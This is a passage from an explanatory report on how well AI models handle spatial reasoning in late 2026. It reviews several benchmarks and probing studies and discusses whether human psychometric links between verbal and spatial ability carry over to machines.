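The other two studies make Astra look much less capable. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about photographs and video clips that an attentive adult can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a gap between two parked cars, with no scale marked, and asks whether a third would fit. Twenty people got 93.1% right. Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6%. It got only 6.6% with the pictures removed, so it wasn't guessing from the wording of the questions.

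The same model can match people on one set of spatial questions and fall far behind on another partly because Guo and colleagues excluded any question that a closer look at the picture would settle. The answer had to be something the picture implied but didn't show, such as how much room there really is, what lies behind an obstacle or what a person standing elsewhere could see. The headline figure also covers more than spatial ability. Only 176 of the questions concern physical and spatial matters, while the rest ask about causes, people's intentions and patterns. Most models did worst on the social questions. Astra's score on the physical and spatial questions alone was also 53.6%, against 94.9% for people, so the gap is just as wide there.

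The selection of questions somewhat favours people. Reviewers had to agree unanimously on every answer, and they rejected 85% of the 3,466 drafted questions. Questions chosen this way are bound to be easy for people, and nobody applied a similar filter for models. This probably inflates the human score by a few points, but it can't account for a gap of 40 points, since a model that interpreted scenes as people do would have given the same answers as the reviewers.

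Letting the models use tools raised their scores but did not close the gap. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7% when it could crop, zoom and run code over many steps, and Astra reached 59.3%, the best result of any setup.

In November, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Cipher Bench*, gave eight models 40 original puzzles, each made of one to three line drawings and no explanation. The models had an hour per puzzle, could write and run code, and had to produce exactly the right answer. Astra managed 26.7% overall, which sounds like another failure of spatial ability, but the breakdown points the other way. These are the best results of the three leading models:

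| Type of puzzle | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, rotating and projecting shapes | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Logic under constraints | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out a hidden rule | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Recognizing a code, such as Braille or wordplay | 13% | 13% | 10% |

The spatial puzzles were by far the easiest for all three. A typical one shows a flat cardboard cutout with a symbol on each face, and the solver has to mentally fold it into a cube and then read the symbols in the right order. The drawing usually makes the task clear, and the difficulty is in carrying it out. In the other puzzles, the models mostly failed to work out what the task was. When Hong and colleagues added a hint stating the rule on ten of the puzzles, average accuracy across three OpenAI models rose from 12% to 51%, and from 0% to 85% on the hidden-rule puzzles.

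Each category has only ten puzzles, so Astra's 80% is 24 successes in 30 attempts at them. Two experts checked that every puzzle has a single answer that follows from the drawings, but that doesn't show how many people would solve them in an hour, and quite possibly most wouldn't. The score also depends on reasoning effort, and Astra got 20% on the spatial puzzles at its lowest setting. The other five models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, solved almost none of the puzzles in any category.

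### Which spatial skills still lag

By November 2026, the best systems were no longer behind people on tests where the material shows every shape and position. Astra matches people on spatial questions about flat images and beats them at games on a grid. The best systems have probably also caught up on folding and rotation from clear drawings, although nobody has compared the 80% score on those tasks with ordinary people's scores. These tasks are close to what psychologists have traditionally put in a spatial test battery. GPT-4o could not have solved a paper-folding item like the one French and colleagues used, but there is no good reason to expect Astra to have much difficulty with it.

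Astra lags in judging the depth and scale of real places. On the *Sixth Sense* questions, it got about 22% right when asked whether someone or something could reach a given spot, about 44% when asked what could be seen from a position other than the camera's, and about 56% when asked whether objects would fit or work together. Tools helped little on the reach questions, perhaps because enlarging a flat photograph adds no depth. Each set has only 27 to 50 questions, so the exact figures could easily shift. Precise distances and 3D shapes are the other clear weakness, as the September error rates show.

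The weakest skill also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Astra on the *Sixth Sense* test overall, but it answered about 16 of the 27 reach questions correctly (59%), while Astra answered 6. A model's rank on one spatial skill is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in 2024 similarly differed between Visual Puzzles and Figure Weights.

Most of the best picture-based results come from GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2, in November. None of the three autumn studies included GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Those three models have nearly perfect scores on the grid games, but they read the boards as text. On the *Sixth Sense* questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, got 30%, and Astra, released in September, got 54%. With scores rising that fast, the figure for reach may already be too low.

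## Why spatial scores lag, and how AI systems solve spatial problems

In late 2026 the best AI systems do well when a problem gives every position exactly, but much worse when they have to judge depth or distance from a photograph. They may misread the picture, fail to use what they have read from it, or be unable to imagine a change that it doesn't show. Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly on models somewhat older than the current best.

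### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A vision-language model adds a second network, the vision encoder, which cuts a picture into small square patches and produces a list of numbers for each. For example, a photograph of 448 × 448 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The encoder passes information between patches, so the numbers for a patch of chair leg also reflect the rest of the chair. A small connector then converts the lists into the form the language model uses for text, often merging neighbouring patches. The language model receives the picture and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

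AI systems can lose spatial information at several points. Many image encoders learned by matching pictures to captions, and captions usually name objects without giving angles or distances. When a question involves two pictures, the encoder typically processes each one separately, so the language model has to compare them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish how their newest models handle pictures, but open models mostly work this way.

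### Misreading the picture

In early 2024 the journalist Maxim Lott gave chatbots matrix problems from IQ tests and noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a figure it had misread. He then described all 35 problems from Mensa Norway's online test in words, which he hoped were precise enough for a clever blind person to draw the figures. GPT-4 had done too badly on the pictures to get a score. It averaged 13 right answers on the descriptions, which Lott converted to an IQ of 85. Someone guessing would get about six right, or 63.5 on his scale.

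Better input may explain only part of the improvement, because someone who describes a matrix in words has already solved part of the problem by dividing it into shapes and choosing which features to mention. Matrix problems are also only partly spatial, so the experiment mainly shows that poor vision was hiding some of GPT-4's reasoning.

Lott later published scores for both formats on his website, Tracking AI. In June 2025, the version of OpenAI's o3 that worked from the pictures scored 86, and models that read the problems as text generally did better, according to the blog Mr Branding (2025). By April 2026, a version of GPT-5.4 Pro working from the pictures shared the top score of 145, ten points above the best of 2025, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). Both reports are second-hand. The test is also free online, so newer models may have been trained on its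 problems. But Google's Gemini models also closed the gap between algebra in words and in pictures, and they did so on a newer test. Misreading was a good explanation of failures on flat figures in 2024, but it explains much less now.

### Information that a model doesn't use

Pictures of solid objects are harder. For a benchmark called OR-Bench, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, used turntable photographs of 73 products, taken every five degrees. They left out objects such as round vases, which look much the same from every side. Twelve models and five people answered questions about pairs of photographs:

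| Question | Guessing | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Has it turned by under 60°, 60° to 120°, or more? | 33% | 41% | 53% | 89% |
| Has it turned by less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 33% | 38% | 40% | 93% |
| By exactly how many degrees (nine options)? | 11% | 22% | 35% | 57% |

The high scores on the first question are weaker evidence of spatial ability than they seem, because the two photographs were the same file whenever the object hadn't turned. A model only had to check whether the pictures were identical.

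On the last question, people's mistakes were mostly near misses, such as 45° instead of 30°. Wang and colleagues found that 91.8% to 100% of the answers from three small open models were 0°, 90° or 180°, although the correct answer was one of those angles only a third of the time. The results were similar when the researchers removed the pictures, so the models seem to have defaulted to the angles that are most common in text. GPT-5.4 did this less, but still gave one of those three angles 69% of the time.

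Wang and colleagues then used probes to check whether the missing information was inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers without changing the model. The researchers ran the pairs of photographs through a model, recorded its numbers at one layer, and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer. The probe's guess is the answer with the highest sum. The researchers tested each probe on objects they hadn't used to fit it. A weighted sum can't do much reasoning, so a good score means the layer already held the information in an easily readable form.

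On the question with three ranges of angle, the three models got between 32% and 42% right. Probes that read an early layer of the vision encoder got between 52% and 59%, and probes that read the final numbers from which the model computes its answer got between 44% and 54%. Probes trained on shuffled labels did worse than guessing, which suggests that the original probes had found real information about rotation. But people got 89%, and the early-layer probes closed only between a quarter and a half of the gap between the models and people. For exact angles, the probes that read the final numbers did hardly better than the models. A more flexible probe might recover more.

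Wang and colleagues also trained a small decoder to read the unused angle information from the vision encoder and add the rough angle to the question as text. This raised the three models' average scores across the benchmark's eight tasks by 8 to 13 points. The best of them, the small Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 58%, ahead of GPT-5.4's 54%. Even when given the correct rough angle instead of the decoder's guess, the models scored only 60% to 65%, against 82% for people, so they evidently had trouble using the angle as well as finding it.

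BedBench, another test from 2026, shows a much wider gap between what a model takes in and what it answers. The task is to count the cubes of each colour in an object made of 10 to 15 joined cubes, drawn from two opposite sides. Thirty volunteers each tried one object, and 28 of them (93.3%) got every count right. The best of 16 models scored 7.2%.

This scoring is strict, since a model that gets each of eight colours right 70% of the time will get all eight right only about 6% of the time. But the twelve open models got only about a third of the individual counts right, and asking about one colour at a time didn't help. The three-dimensional drawing seems to cause most of the difficulty. Qwen3.5-27B got 3.0% on the objects and 52.4% when the same cubes appeared as separate flat tiles. Most of its remaining errors on the tiles came from confusing gold with yellow, and counting those as one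 colour raised its scores to 6.0% on the objects and 89.8% on the tiles.

The researchers trained a probe on 800 other objects to predict the counts from the numbers that the vision half of Qwen3.5-27B passes to the language half. The probe got every count right for 65.0% of the test objects, compared with 3.0% for the model. Unlike a weighted sum, the probe could learn which patches to use, so it did some of the counting itself. Its score shows that enough information for counting reached the language half, but not that the language half ever held the totals.

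A second experiment supports that reading. The researchers trained only the language half on the same 800 objects, leaving the vision half unchanged, and the score rose to 68.6%. Even then, when they showed the model an object and asked which colours were most common, it was right only 35.0% of the time, compared with 74.2% when they gave it its own counts as text. The model could make little use of a correct count in its own output until it received that count as text.

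The newest models in either test were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are now some way behind. Researchers probed only open models, because probing requires access to a model's internal numbers. Nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system in most of the autumn's picture tests. Unused information is a well-established cause of failure in small and medium-sized open models, but only a plausible one in the best systems.

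### Missing mental imagery

People report solving rotation problems by turning an object in their minds. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, asked whether language models fail because they lack a similar ability. In each of their 40 problems, a model saw one stack of cubes and three others, and had to pick the one that was not a rotation of the first. People scored about 79% in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 scored 50%, and five other models scored between 20% and 40%, compared with 33% for guessing.

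Hayashi and Hirata then gave GPT-5.2 an outside tool so that it didn't have to imagine the rotations. The tool kept each stack as a three-dimensional model, turned it on commands such as "left:30", and sent back a picture of the result. GPT-5.2 could turn a stack any number of times to try to match it to the original. Over ten runs it scored between 50% and 62.5%, and GPT-5.4 did no better. But when the researchers added a reset command that showed every stack from the same standard viewpoint, GPT-5.2 scored between 85% and 97.5%.

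GPT-5.2 lacked more than the ability to hold and turn an image, which the tool should have supplied. The reset results show that it could compare two stacks from the same viewpoint but couldn't work out how to get from one viewpoint to another. In a separate check, Hayashi and Hirata turned an object by 15 degrees in each of six directions, and GPT-5.2 named the direction correctly once. When the object had tipped down, GPT-5.2 answered "up" because the top was visible. It succeeded in 14 of 80 attempts to turn one stack to match another. A specialized network called VGGT, which learned from pictures labelled with camera positions, found the right rotation in 41 of the 80. Like language models, VGGT is a transformer, so this type of network can learn the skill.

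Hayashi and Hirata call the problem "functional aphantasia", a metaphor based on the inability to picture things in the mind. The metaphor fits their results only loosely, since the model mostly lacked a sense of how two views relate. The test had only 40 problems, so the difference between 50% and 62.5% is five problems.

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested imagination more directly, and on current systems. A model sees a photograph of a tabletop and reads that one object will move a certain distance in a certain direction. It then answers a question about the new arrangement, such as which object is now nearest to another. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about a photograph taken after the real move. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% when it had to imagine the result, 3.1 points lower than when it could see it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the gap was 5.0 points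 at its lowest reasoning effort and 1.4 points at its highest. People who had to imagine the result scored 77.2%, often answering as if nothing had moved.

The best systems, then, lose little accuracy when they have to imagine a simple move. Astra answered about half of the 1,083 questions, so its 3.1-point difference amounts to about 17 questions. Each move was a straight slide of one object, and the difference might be larger for harder changes, such as turning or folding. Scores were much lower in computer-generated rooms, where Astra got 60.2% and people 64.2%. Seeing the result didn't help the models there, and their errors were mostly about distance. They had trouble judging how far apart things are in a single picture, as with the questions about reach and depth that Astra got wrong elsewhere.

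Having a model draw pictures to reason with has not yet helped. Liu and colleagues had one system, PSI-0.6, draw the scene after the move and then answer from its own drawing. It scored 50.7%, compared with 55.7% when it answered directly. The drawings lost details that the questions depended on, such as the coloured dot that marked an object.

### Whether reasoning in words helps

Problems posed in text can test spatial reasoning without vision. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described household scenes in eight languages and asked 13 models about them. The models did fairly well on questions about stated facts but badly on questions that required reasoning from a position inside the scene or after a turn. In English, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on the facts and about 23% on these viewpoint questions. Every model that scored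 above 40% on the facts scored less than half as much on the viewpoint questions.

Poor vision can't explain a failure like this, because the questions were text, but the failure doesn't show a weakness unique to machines either. In a small pilot, people working from the same text scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues attribute this to limited working memory, but the zeros may also mean that the questions or the marking were unreasonably hard. Most of the models tested were old or small, and newer systems have scored near-perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games while reading the board as text.

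Pan and colleagues also tried telling the models to reason step by step. On the viewpoint questions this raised DeepSeek's score by 32 points and lowered that of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 16. Tests with pictures give similarly mixed results:

| Task | Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about turned objects (OR-Bench) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8% | 47.1% |
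| Questions about turned objects (OR-Bench) | InternVL3.5-8B | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| How many colours a stack of cubes has (BedBench) | Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, average | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| How many cubes it has (BedBench) | Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, average | 37.4% | 19.8% |
| Imagining a move on a tabletop (FlowBench) | GPT-6 Astra | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Imagining a move on a tabletop (FlowBench) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.3% | 88.9% |

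The two BedBench tasks suggest why. A model can list colours one at a time and check each against the list. To count the cubes, it has to work out which ones appear in both views, and longer reasoning mostly revisited that question without settling it. The researchers read 44 reasoning records that had ended in a wrong answer, and in 42 of them the model had misread the picture. Once a model had written down a wrong description, it usually kept reasoning from it. Words help with the steps after a correct reading but can't repair an incorrect one. Small models also gain less than large ones, perhaps because they make more mistakes along the way.

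### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a system can do by reasoning in symbols when it reads its input exactly. Astra could carry notes forward from one move to the next, and ARC Prize published some of them. In one game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. In another, it planned a sequence of changes to two mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the mechanisms' colours. Other notes listed which cell to click to lengthen, shorten or rotate a part.

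Other models also kept notes, but ARC Prize thought Astra's were unusually precise and compact. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

The notes don't show everything that goes on inside Astra, and ARC Prize can't see its hidden reasoning. A network trained only on Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board, and Astra may have something similar as well as its algebra. But the notes do show that a written record of coordinates and rules was enough to play by.

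### Whether a symbolic solution counts as spatial ability

Even the classic test of mental rotation can be solved with exact symbols. Suppose the path from one end of a four-cube shape to the other goes one step east, one north and one up. Turning the shape a quarter turn on its base gives north, west, up. A mirror image gives west, north, up. The first two paths turn left and then go up, while the mirror image turns right and then goes up. No rotation can change a left turn into a right turn, as long as the direction of the last step always counts as "up". A solver who has the three directions can therefore reject the mirror image without mentally rotating the shape.

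One answer is that the solver has spatial ability even though it uses algebra, because it correctly judges which shapes match under rotation, and the test measures that skill, whatever the method. People also solve spatial problems in different ways, and psychologists give the same mark to an examinee who compares features as to one who rotates the object mentally. Engineering software rotates parts by multiplying coordinates, and does so more accurately than anyone can in their head.

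The other answer is that the algebra begins after the spatial work is finished. A person or a system first had to look at the drawing and see that the path went east, north and up. Spatial ability in people includes that step, as well as seeing depth and judging how an object would look from elsewhere. A blindfolded person who hears coordinates and calculates how shapes rotate is showing mathematical skill, which we wouldn't expect to help much in packing a car. A test that supplies a list of coordinates therefore leaves out much of what a spatial test is meant to measure.

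The second answer is the better guide to what a score predicts. A person's rotation score helps predict how well they will pack a car, because people nearly always start from what they see. A machine's score on a grid of cells predicts its performance fairly well on other problems that give exact positions, but tells us little about how it will handle photographs. The first answer is still right about the method, since a system that could read a scene accurately and then calculate would lack nothing that matters in practice.

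### Where the method makes a difference

Much useful spatial work involves building plans, maps, machine parts and circuit layouts, which are already stored as exact coordinates. A system that reasons in symbols can work with these files without vision. People can also check its notes, and a wrong coordinate in a written plan is easier to find than a mistake in a mental picture.

Reasoning in words is harder when the things in a picture have no names. In *Where and Why Is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to trace tangled wires, count irregular shapes and follow arrows between scattered blobs. One version described positions in words, and another wrote coordinates as it reasoned. On the wires, the version using words scored 24.4% and the one using coordinates scored 69.3%. When the researchers added text labels to the pictures, words did better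 than coordinates on all three tasks.

The researchers then made BrickVision, a test that uses piles of toy bricks that are hard to tell apart in words. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7%, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 26.1%. A small model they trained on similar pictures scored 82.9% with coordinates and 61.2% with words alone. Coordinates are still symbols, so this supports the symbolic method, provided that a model can point accurately at the objects it refers to. Even Astra counted correctly only 25.2% of the time when asked how many bricks of one size had a smaller brick resting on them.

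Written reasoning can also be too slow. The ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to act, but a robot catching a falling cup doesn't have time to write out its reasoning first. In OR-Bench, written reasoning took about 2.4 times as long as the decoder that passed along a rough angle, and its answers were worse.

If someone measures the sofa, the stairs and the ceiling, a system that calculates should judge whether the sofa will fit round the bend in the staircase more reliably than most people can by eye. If it has only a photograph, it first has to estimate the width of the stairs, and correct algebra won't fix an estimate that is ten centimetres out.

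## Whether the human link between abilities carries over to machines

In 2024 GPT-4o scored 141 on the Wechsler scale's verbal index. Verbal and spatial scores correlated about .60 in Project TALENT, so the expected perceptual score for a person with a verbal score of 141 is 100 + .60 × 41, or about 125. Scores vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − .60²) = 12 points, so about two thirds of such people would score between 113 and 137. GPT-4o scored 58 on the perceptual index, more than five of these 12-point standard deviations below the prediction.

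The Wechsler perceptual index isn't identical to Project TALENT's spatial score, so the .60 correlation is only approximate, but the exact value hardly matters. At .50, GPT-4o's perceptual score would still be nearly five standard deviations below the forecast, and at .70 more than six. The bell curve underestimates how many people have very uneven abilities. Christopher, who knew more than fifteen languages, had a performance IQ at 13 that was over four standard deviations below the forecast from his verbal IQ. But he was so unusual that two linguists wrote a book about him, whereas all six vision-language models in the 2024 Wechsler study fell about four to six standard deviations below their forecasts.

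The forecast could have gone wrong because the tests didn't measure in machines what they measure in people. Or the tests may have been valid, but verbal and perceptual ability may not be correlated in machines as they are in people.

### What human norms assume

A norm table converts a raw score into a position among people. To read 141 as "the verbal ability of someone in the top 0.3%", one has to assume that the test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in the machine and in the people who supplied the norms. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. In a factor model, each test score has three parts:

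score = starting level + (loading × ability) + whatever is specific to that test

Invariance requires both groups to have the same starting level and the same loading. Otherwise, equal ability produces unequal scores. Suppose a matrix test has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and each standard deviation of reasoning ability adds 2 points. A person two standard deviations above average in reasoning will score about 14. A machine that reasons equally well but misreads many of the figures, so that its starting level is 3 instead of 10, would score 7, which is the 16th percentile in the norm table. The error can also inflate a machine's score, as it did when models could see the digits they had to repeat in the Wechsler memory tests.

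To check invariance, psychologists give the same tests to large samples of the two groups they are comparing and fit the same factor model to each. They then force the loadings and starting levels to be equal across the groups and see whether the model fits much worse. Comparing humans with AI this way would take a large sample of AI systems that had all taken the Wechsler scale, but the 2024 study had ten.

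A rougher check is whether the same things are hard for people and machines. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten AI models and small groups of people three clinical tests, in several text and picture versions: matrix problems, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The researchers then compared patterns of strong and weak results. Two people's patterns typically correlated at .79. The correlation with people was .79 for Gemini 3 Pro and .72 for GPT-5, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. Models with negative correlations tended to do relatively well where people struggled. The human pattern is itself uncertain, because only 11 people took two of the tests and nine took the text matrices. Still, human norms are a poor guide to a system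 that finds different things difficult.

Training data can also break invariance. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) points out that many conditions for a valid test depend on who takes it. If the questions appeared in a model's training text, the test may measure the model's memory, even if it measures reasoning in people.

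Invariance alone wouldn't justify the forecast, though. A ruler measures length equally well in people and kangaroos, but a table that predicts foot length from height in people will be badly wrong about kangaroos. Estimating the correlation between verbal and spatial ability in AI systems requires data from those systems.

### Factor analyses of AI models

Several researchers have collected such data by treating each AI model as a person taking a battery of tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 text tasks. The team included Andrew Conway, who had co-written process overlap theory. Scores on pairs of tasks correlated .56 on average, a little more than on human tests. Three factors explained 82% of the variance: comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such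 as arithmetic word problems) and language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text).

With so few models, the three-factor solution's fit was far from acceptable (CFI .70, RMSEA .26). Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that handles small samples better and found much the same three groups, which is some reassurance.

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed a far larger sample of 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance. A single factor also explained 85% of the variance in a second set of 88 models on ten other tests. In 100 random splits of the leaderboard's tests into two batteries of ten, the general factors of the two batteries correlated .99 on average.

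This is much weaker evidence than the "just one *g*" result. Johnson and colleagues compared batteries that different people had designed on different principles. Ilić's main battery had 22 tests, and 19 of them were subject papers from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU. He started with 60 tests and dropped 38 because too many models scored close to chance. That was sensible, since guesses carry no information, but it left tests on which the models already varied in much the same way. He also kept every model on the leaderboard, although many are light modifications of one another. When he and Gilles Gignac returned to the question a year later, they cut 3,862 models to 591 for that reason. The general factor then explained 66% of the variance across 12 tests.

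These are the main results. Human test batteries usually give a general factor of 40 to 50%.

| Study | AI systems | Text tests | Variance explained | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors | .70, .49 and .51 |
| Ilić, leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | 85% by one factor | .48 |
| Ilić, second set | 88 | 10 | 85% by one factor | no data |
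| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor | .54 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component | not given |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor | not given |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a principal component absorbs some of the variance specific to single tests and a common factor doesn't. But every study found more overlap among tests than is normal in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because AI scores contain less noise. Their typical test had about 300 questions and a reliability of .97, against .88 for the Wechsler subtests. Models also don't get tired or bored. The average correlation fell from .73 to .63 among the six shortest tests, so test length explains some of the difference but not all.

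They had also expected four separate abilities below the general one, along the lines of the CHC model, but the model with those four abilities failed. Only one group factor remained, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

### What a battery of text tests leaves open

None of these figures shows that a model's ability extends beyond text. In the six-test example from the first section, the first component accounted for 56% of the variance. The three verbal tests correlate .64 with one another, so without the spatial tests the first component accounts for 1 + (2 × .64) = 2.28 of the 3 units of variance, or 76%.

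So a battery of only verbal tests produces a larger general factor than a balanced battery, even in a population where spatial ability is clearly separate. The 76% would be the same if the verbal and spatial tests correlated .60 or not at all, because the spatial tests aren't in the calculation. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% across ten benchmarks and call it strong evidence of a general capability, but that figure is compatible with any of these correlations.

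Ilić and Gignac used no spatial tests, so they declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, which they would expect to show up across both verbal and spatial tests. They also made a fairer comparison, using only the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scale. Those subtests correlate between .55 and .60 in people, still less than the .73 they found among models. Language models therefore seem to have more uniform text skills than people, but it remains open whether those skills come with any others.

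### Why models differ from one another

Correlations between abilities also reflect different kinds of variation in people and in models. People differ because of their genes, upbringing and schooling, and a sample of adults of similar age contains thousands of combinations of these. Models differ mostly in ways that make one better than another at everything. They vary enormously in size, and a model from 2025 had far more training than one from 2019.

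In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary will correlate strongly because both increase with age. Among pupils who are all ten, the correlation will almost vanish. A sample of language models from several years has the same distortion as the whole school because, as Krakauer remarks, later models tend to be better at everything. He adds that developers know the popular benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them, which has no parallel in the sampling of people for an intelligence test.

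Size alone accounts for much of the overlap in the results of Burnell and colleagues. Comprehension and reasoning correlated .51 with each other, and they correlated .70 and .51 with the logarithm of model size. The standard formula for holding a third variable constant gives

(.51 − .70 × .51) / √((1 − .70²)(1 − .51²)) = .25.

By the same formula, the correlation between comprehension and language modelling falls from .43 to .14, and the one between reasoning and language modelling falls from .22 to about zero. With 29 models, none of the remaining correlations is distinguishable from zero.

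A developer's choices can push two skills in opposite directions, which teaching could not do across the general population. In the same data, models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of .44) and worse at plain language modelling (−.50).

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis was designed for people and doesn't account for model size, so the factor it extracts from AI scores often just measures size. In Kearns's alternative, size influences a set of abilities, which in turn influence test scores, with some measurement error. On leaderboard results, this method fit better than ordinary factor analysis by indices that reward simplicity, and the dominant general factor disappeared.

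The phrase "size under another name" looks too strong for the larger samples. In the table above, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) correlates .48 and .54 with the general factor, so it accounts for less than a third of the variance in that factor. But parameters are only one aspect of scale, and the amount of training might account for much more. The criticism also matters less to someone who only wants to forecast a model's spatial score from its verbal one, because any dependable link will do, whether it comes from size, data or some general ability. However, a link through size disappears among models of similar size, and buyers usually have to choose between such models.

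Krakauer reports signs that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. The drop fits the idea that newer models specialize more, but Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a change. Even if their scores on the four tests were random, the first component would explain more than half of the variance on average.

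### Spatial tests given to many models

In *Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities* (2025), Xu, Lyu and colleagues gave 13 vision-language models nine established psychological tests with 312 questions in all. The tests covered five skills, including mental rotation, finding left and right turns on a street map, and imagining the cross-section of a solid. People averaged 68 out of 100, and the models averaged between 16 and 31.

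The correlations between the five skills were all below .4, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the skills are independent in these models. If so, machines would be very unlike people, whose spatial skills are closely related to one another.

The data can't support that conclusion. With 13 models, an observed correlation of .3 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −.3 and .7. All the models also did badly on the tests. Some scored below the level of guessing, and three scored zero on the street map, partly because Xu and colleagues gave zero to models that kept repeating one answer. When scores are mostly luck, correlations shrink towards zero whatever the underlying abilities are.

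On the spatial tests, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and some small Qwen and Llama models beat larger ones from the same family. Larger models tend to score higher on text tests, but size evidently did little for spatial scores at the time. The models tested were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, however, and the best systems of late 2026 do much better on folding and rotation.

### The reply that models improve together

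A defender of the verbal test can answer that all this misses the broad trend of AI systems improving at both text and pictures over the same years. Haznitrama and colleagues provide some support. Across the ten models they tested, average scores on the three clinical tests, which included pictures, correlated .86 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, ten of them the text benchmarks in the factor analysis.

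But much of the clinical battery was also in text, so the .86 is partly a correlation between two sets of text scores. The score on matrix problems in pictures correlated only .09 with the benchmark average. That figure is uncertain too, because ten models are too few to distinguish it from a true correlation of .6, and two of the ten took the matrix test with their reasoning switched off because they tended to run out of room before answering.

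The trend is clearer among the six Gemini models from the matched algebra test. Scores in words and in pictures both rose between the oldest model and the newest, and across the six models they correlate .93. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, got 62% in words and 28% in pictures. A correlation measures whether two scores rise and fall together, not how far apart they are, so anyone who relied on the .93 to judge how well that model handled pictures would have been badly wrong.

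Skill with text is a better guide to skill with images when comparing successive generations of models than when comparing models of the same generation. If next year's model is much better at text, it will probably be better with images too, because the same companies are spending money on both. But in September 2026 the leading systems were all excellent with text, while their scores on questions about 3D scenes ranged from 67 to 90.

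### Reporting a profile

If one ability is poor evidence of another in machines, it makes sense to measure them all. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and it takes its list of ten abilities from the CHC model. They include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, long-term memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

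GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. The breakdown is more useful than the totals:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

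A profile like this doesn't depend on correlations between abilities, in humans or machines, because no score in it is inferred from another. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "capability contortions," in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model that can keep a whole archive in its context may seem to remember things even though it can't store anything new.

The scheme's designers acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They note that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory and be crippled by amnesia, so they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. Spatial ability has even less weight than memory. The questions on mental rotation and folding belong to visual reasoning, which is worth two of the hundred points. GPT-5 earned neither point, and a system that never learned mental rotation or folding could still score 98%.

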